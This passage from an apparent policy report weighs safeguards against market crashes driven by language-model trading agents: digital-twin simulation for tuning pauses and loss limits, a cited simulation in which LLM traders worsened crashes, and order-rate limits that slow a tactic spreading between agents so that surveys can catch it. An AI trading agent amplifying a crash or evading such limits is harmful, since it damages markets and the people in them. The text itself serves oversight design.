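| Twin with staff | An hour | Everything in the cycle | Too late for a crash |

The simple measures are clearly better for stopping a crash in progress, but a twin is more useful for choosing their settings. An operator could spend several weeks simulating different pause lengths and thresholds, since cycle time hardly matters for this work, and look for side effects such as agents rushing to sell before a pause they expect. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, hard loss limits removed the extra damage that language-model traders caused. An exchange could test whether this holds for its own mix of agents before imposing such limits.

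Limits can also make agents easier to forecast by slowing them down. If agents learn the new tactic from each other's orders, and the operator allows each agent only one order every half hour, the number of agents using the tactic takes 7 hours to double 14 times, instead of 42 minutes. After 4 hours, 256 agents use it, and an hourly survey of 600 agents would find about 15 of them, with 3 hours left to respond. However, the limit also makes every agent react more slowly to real news.
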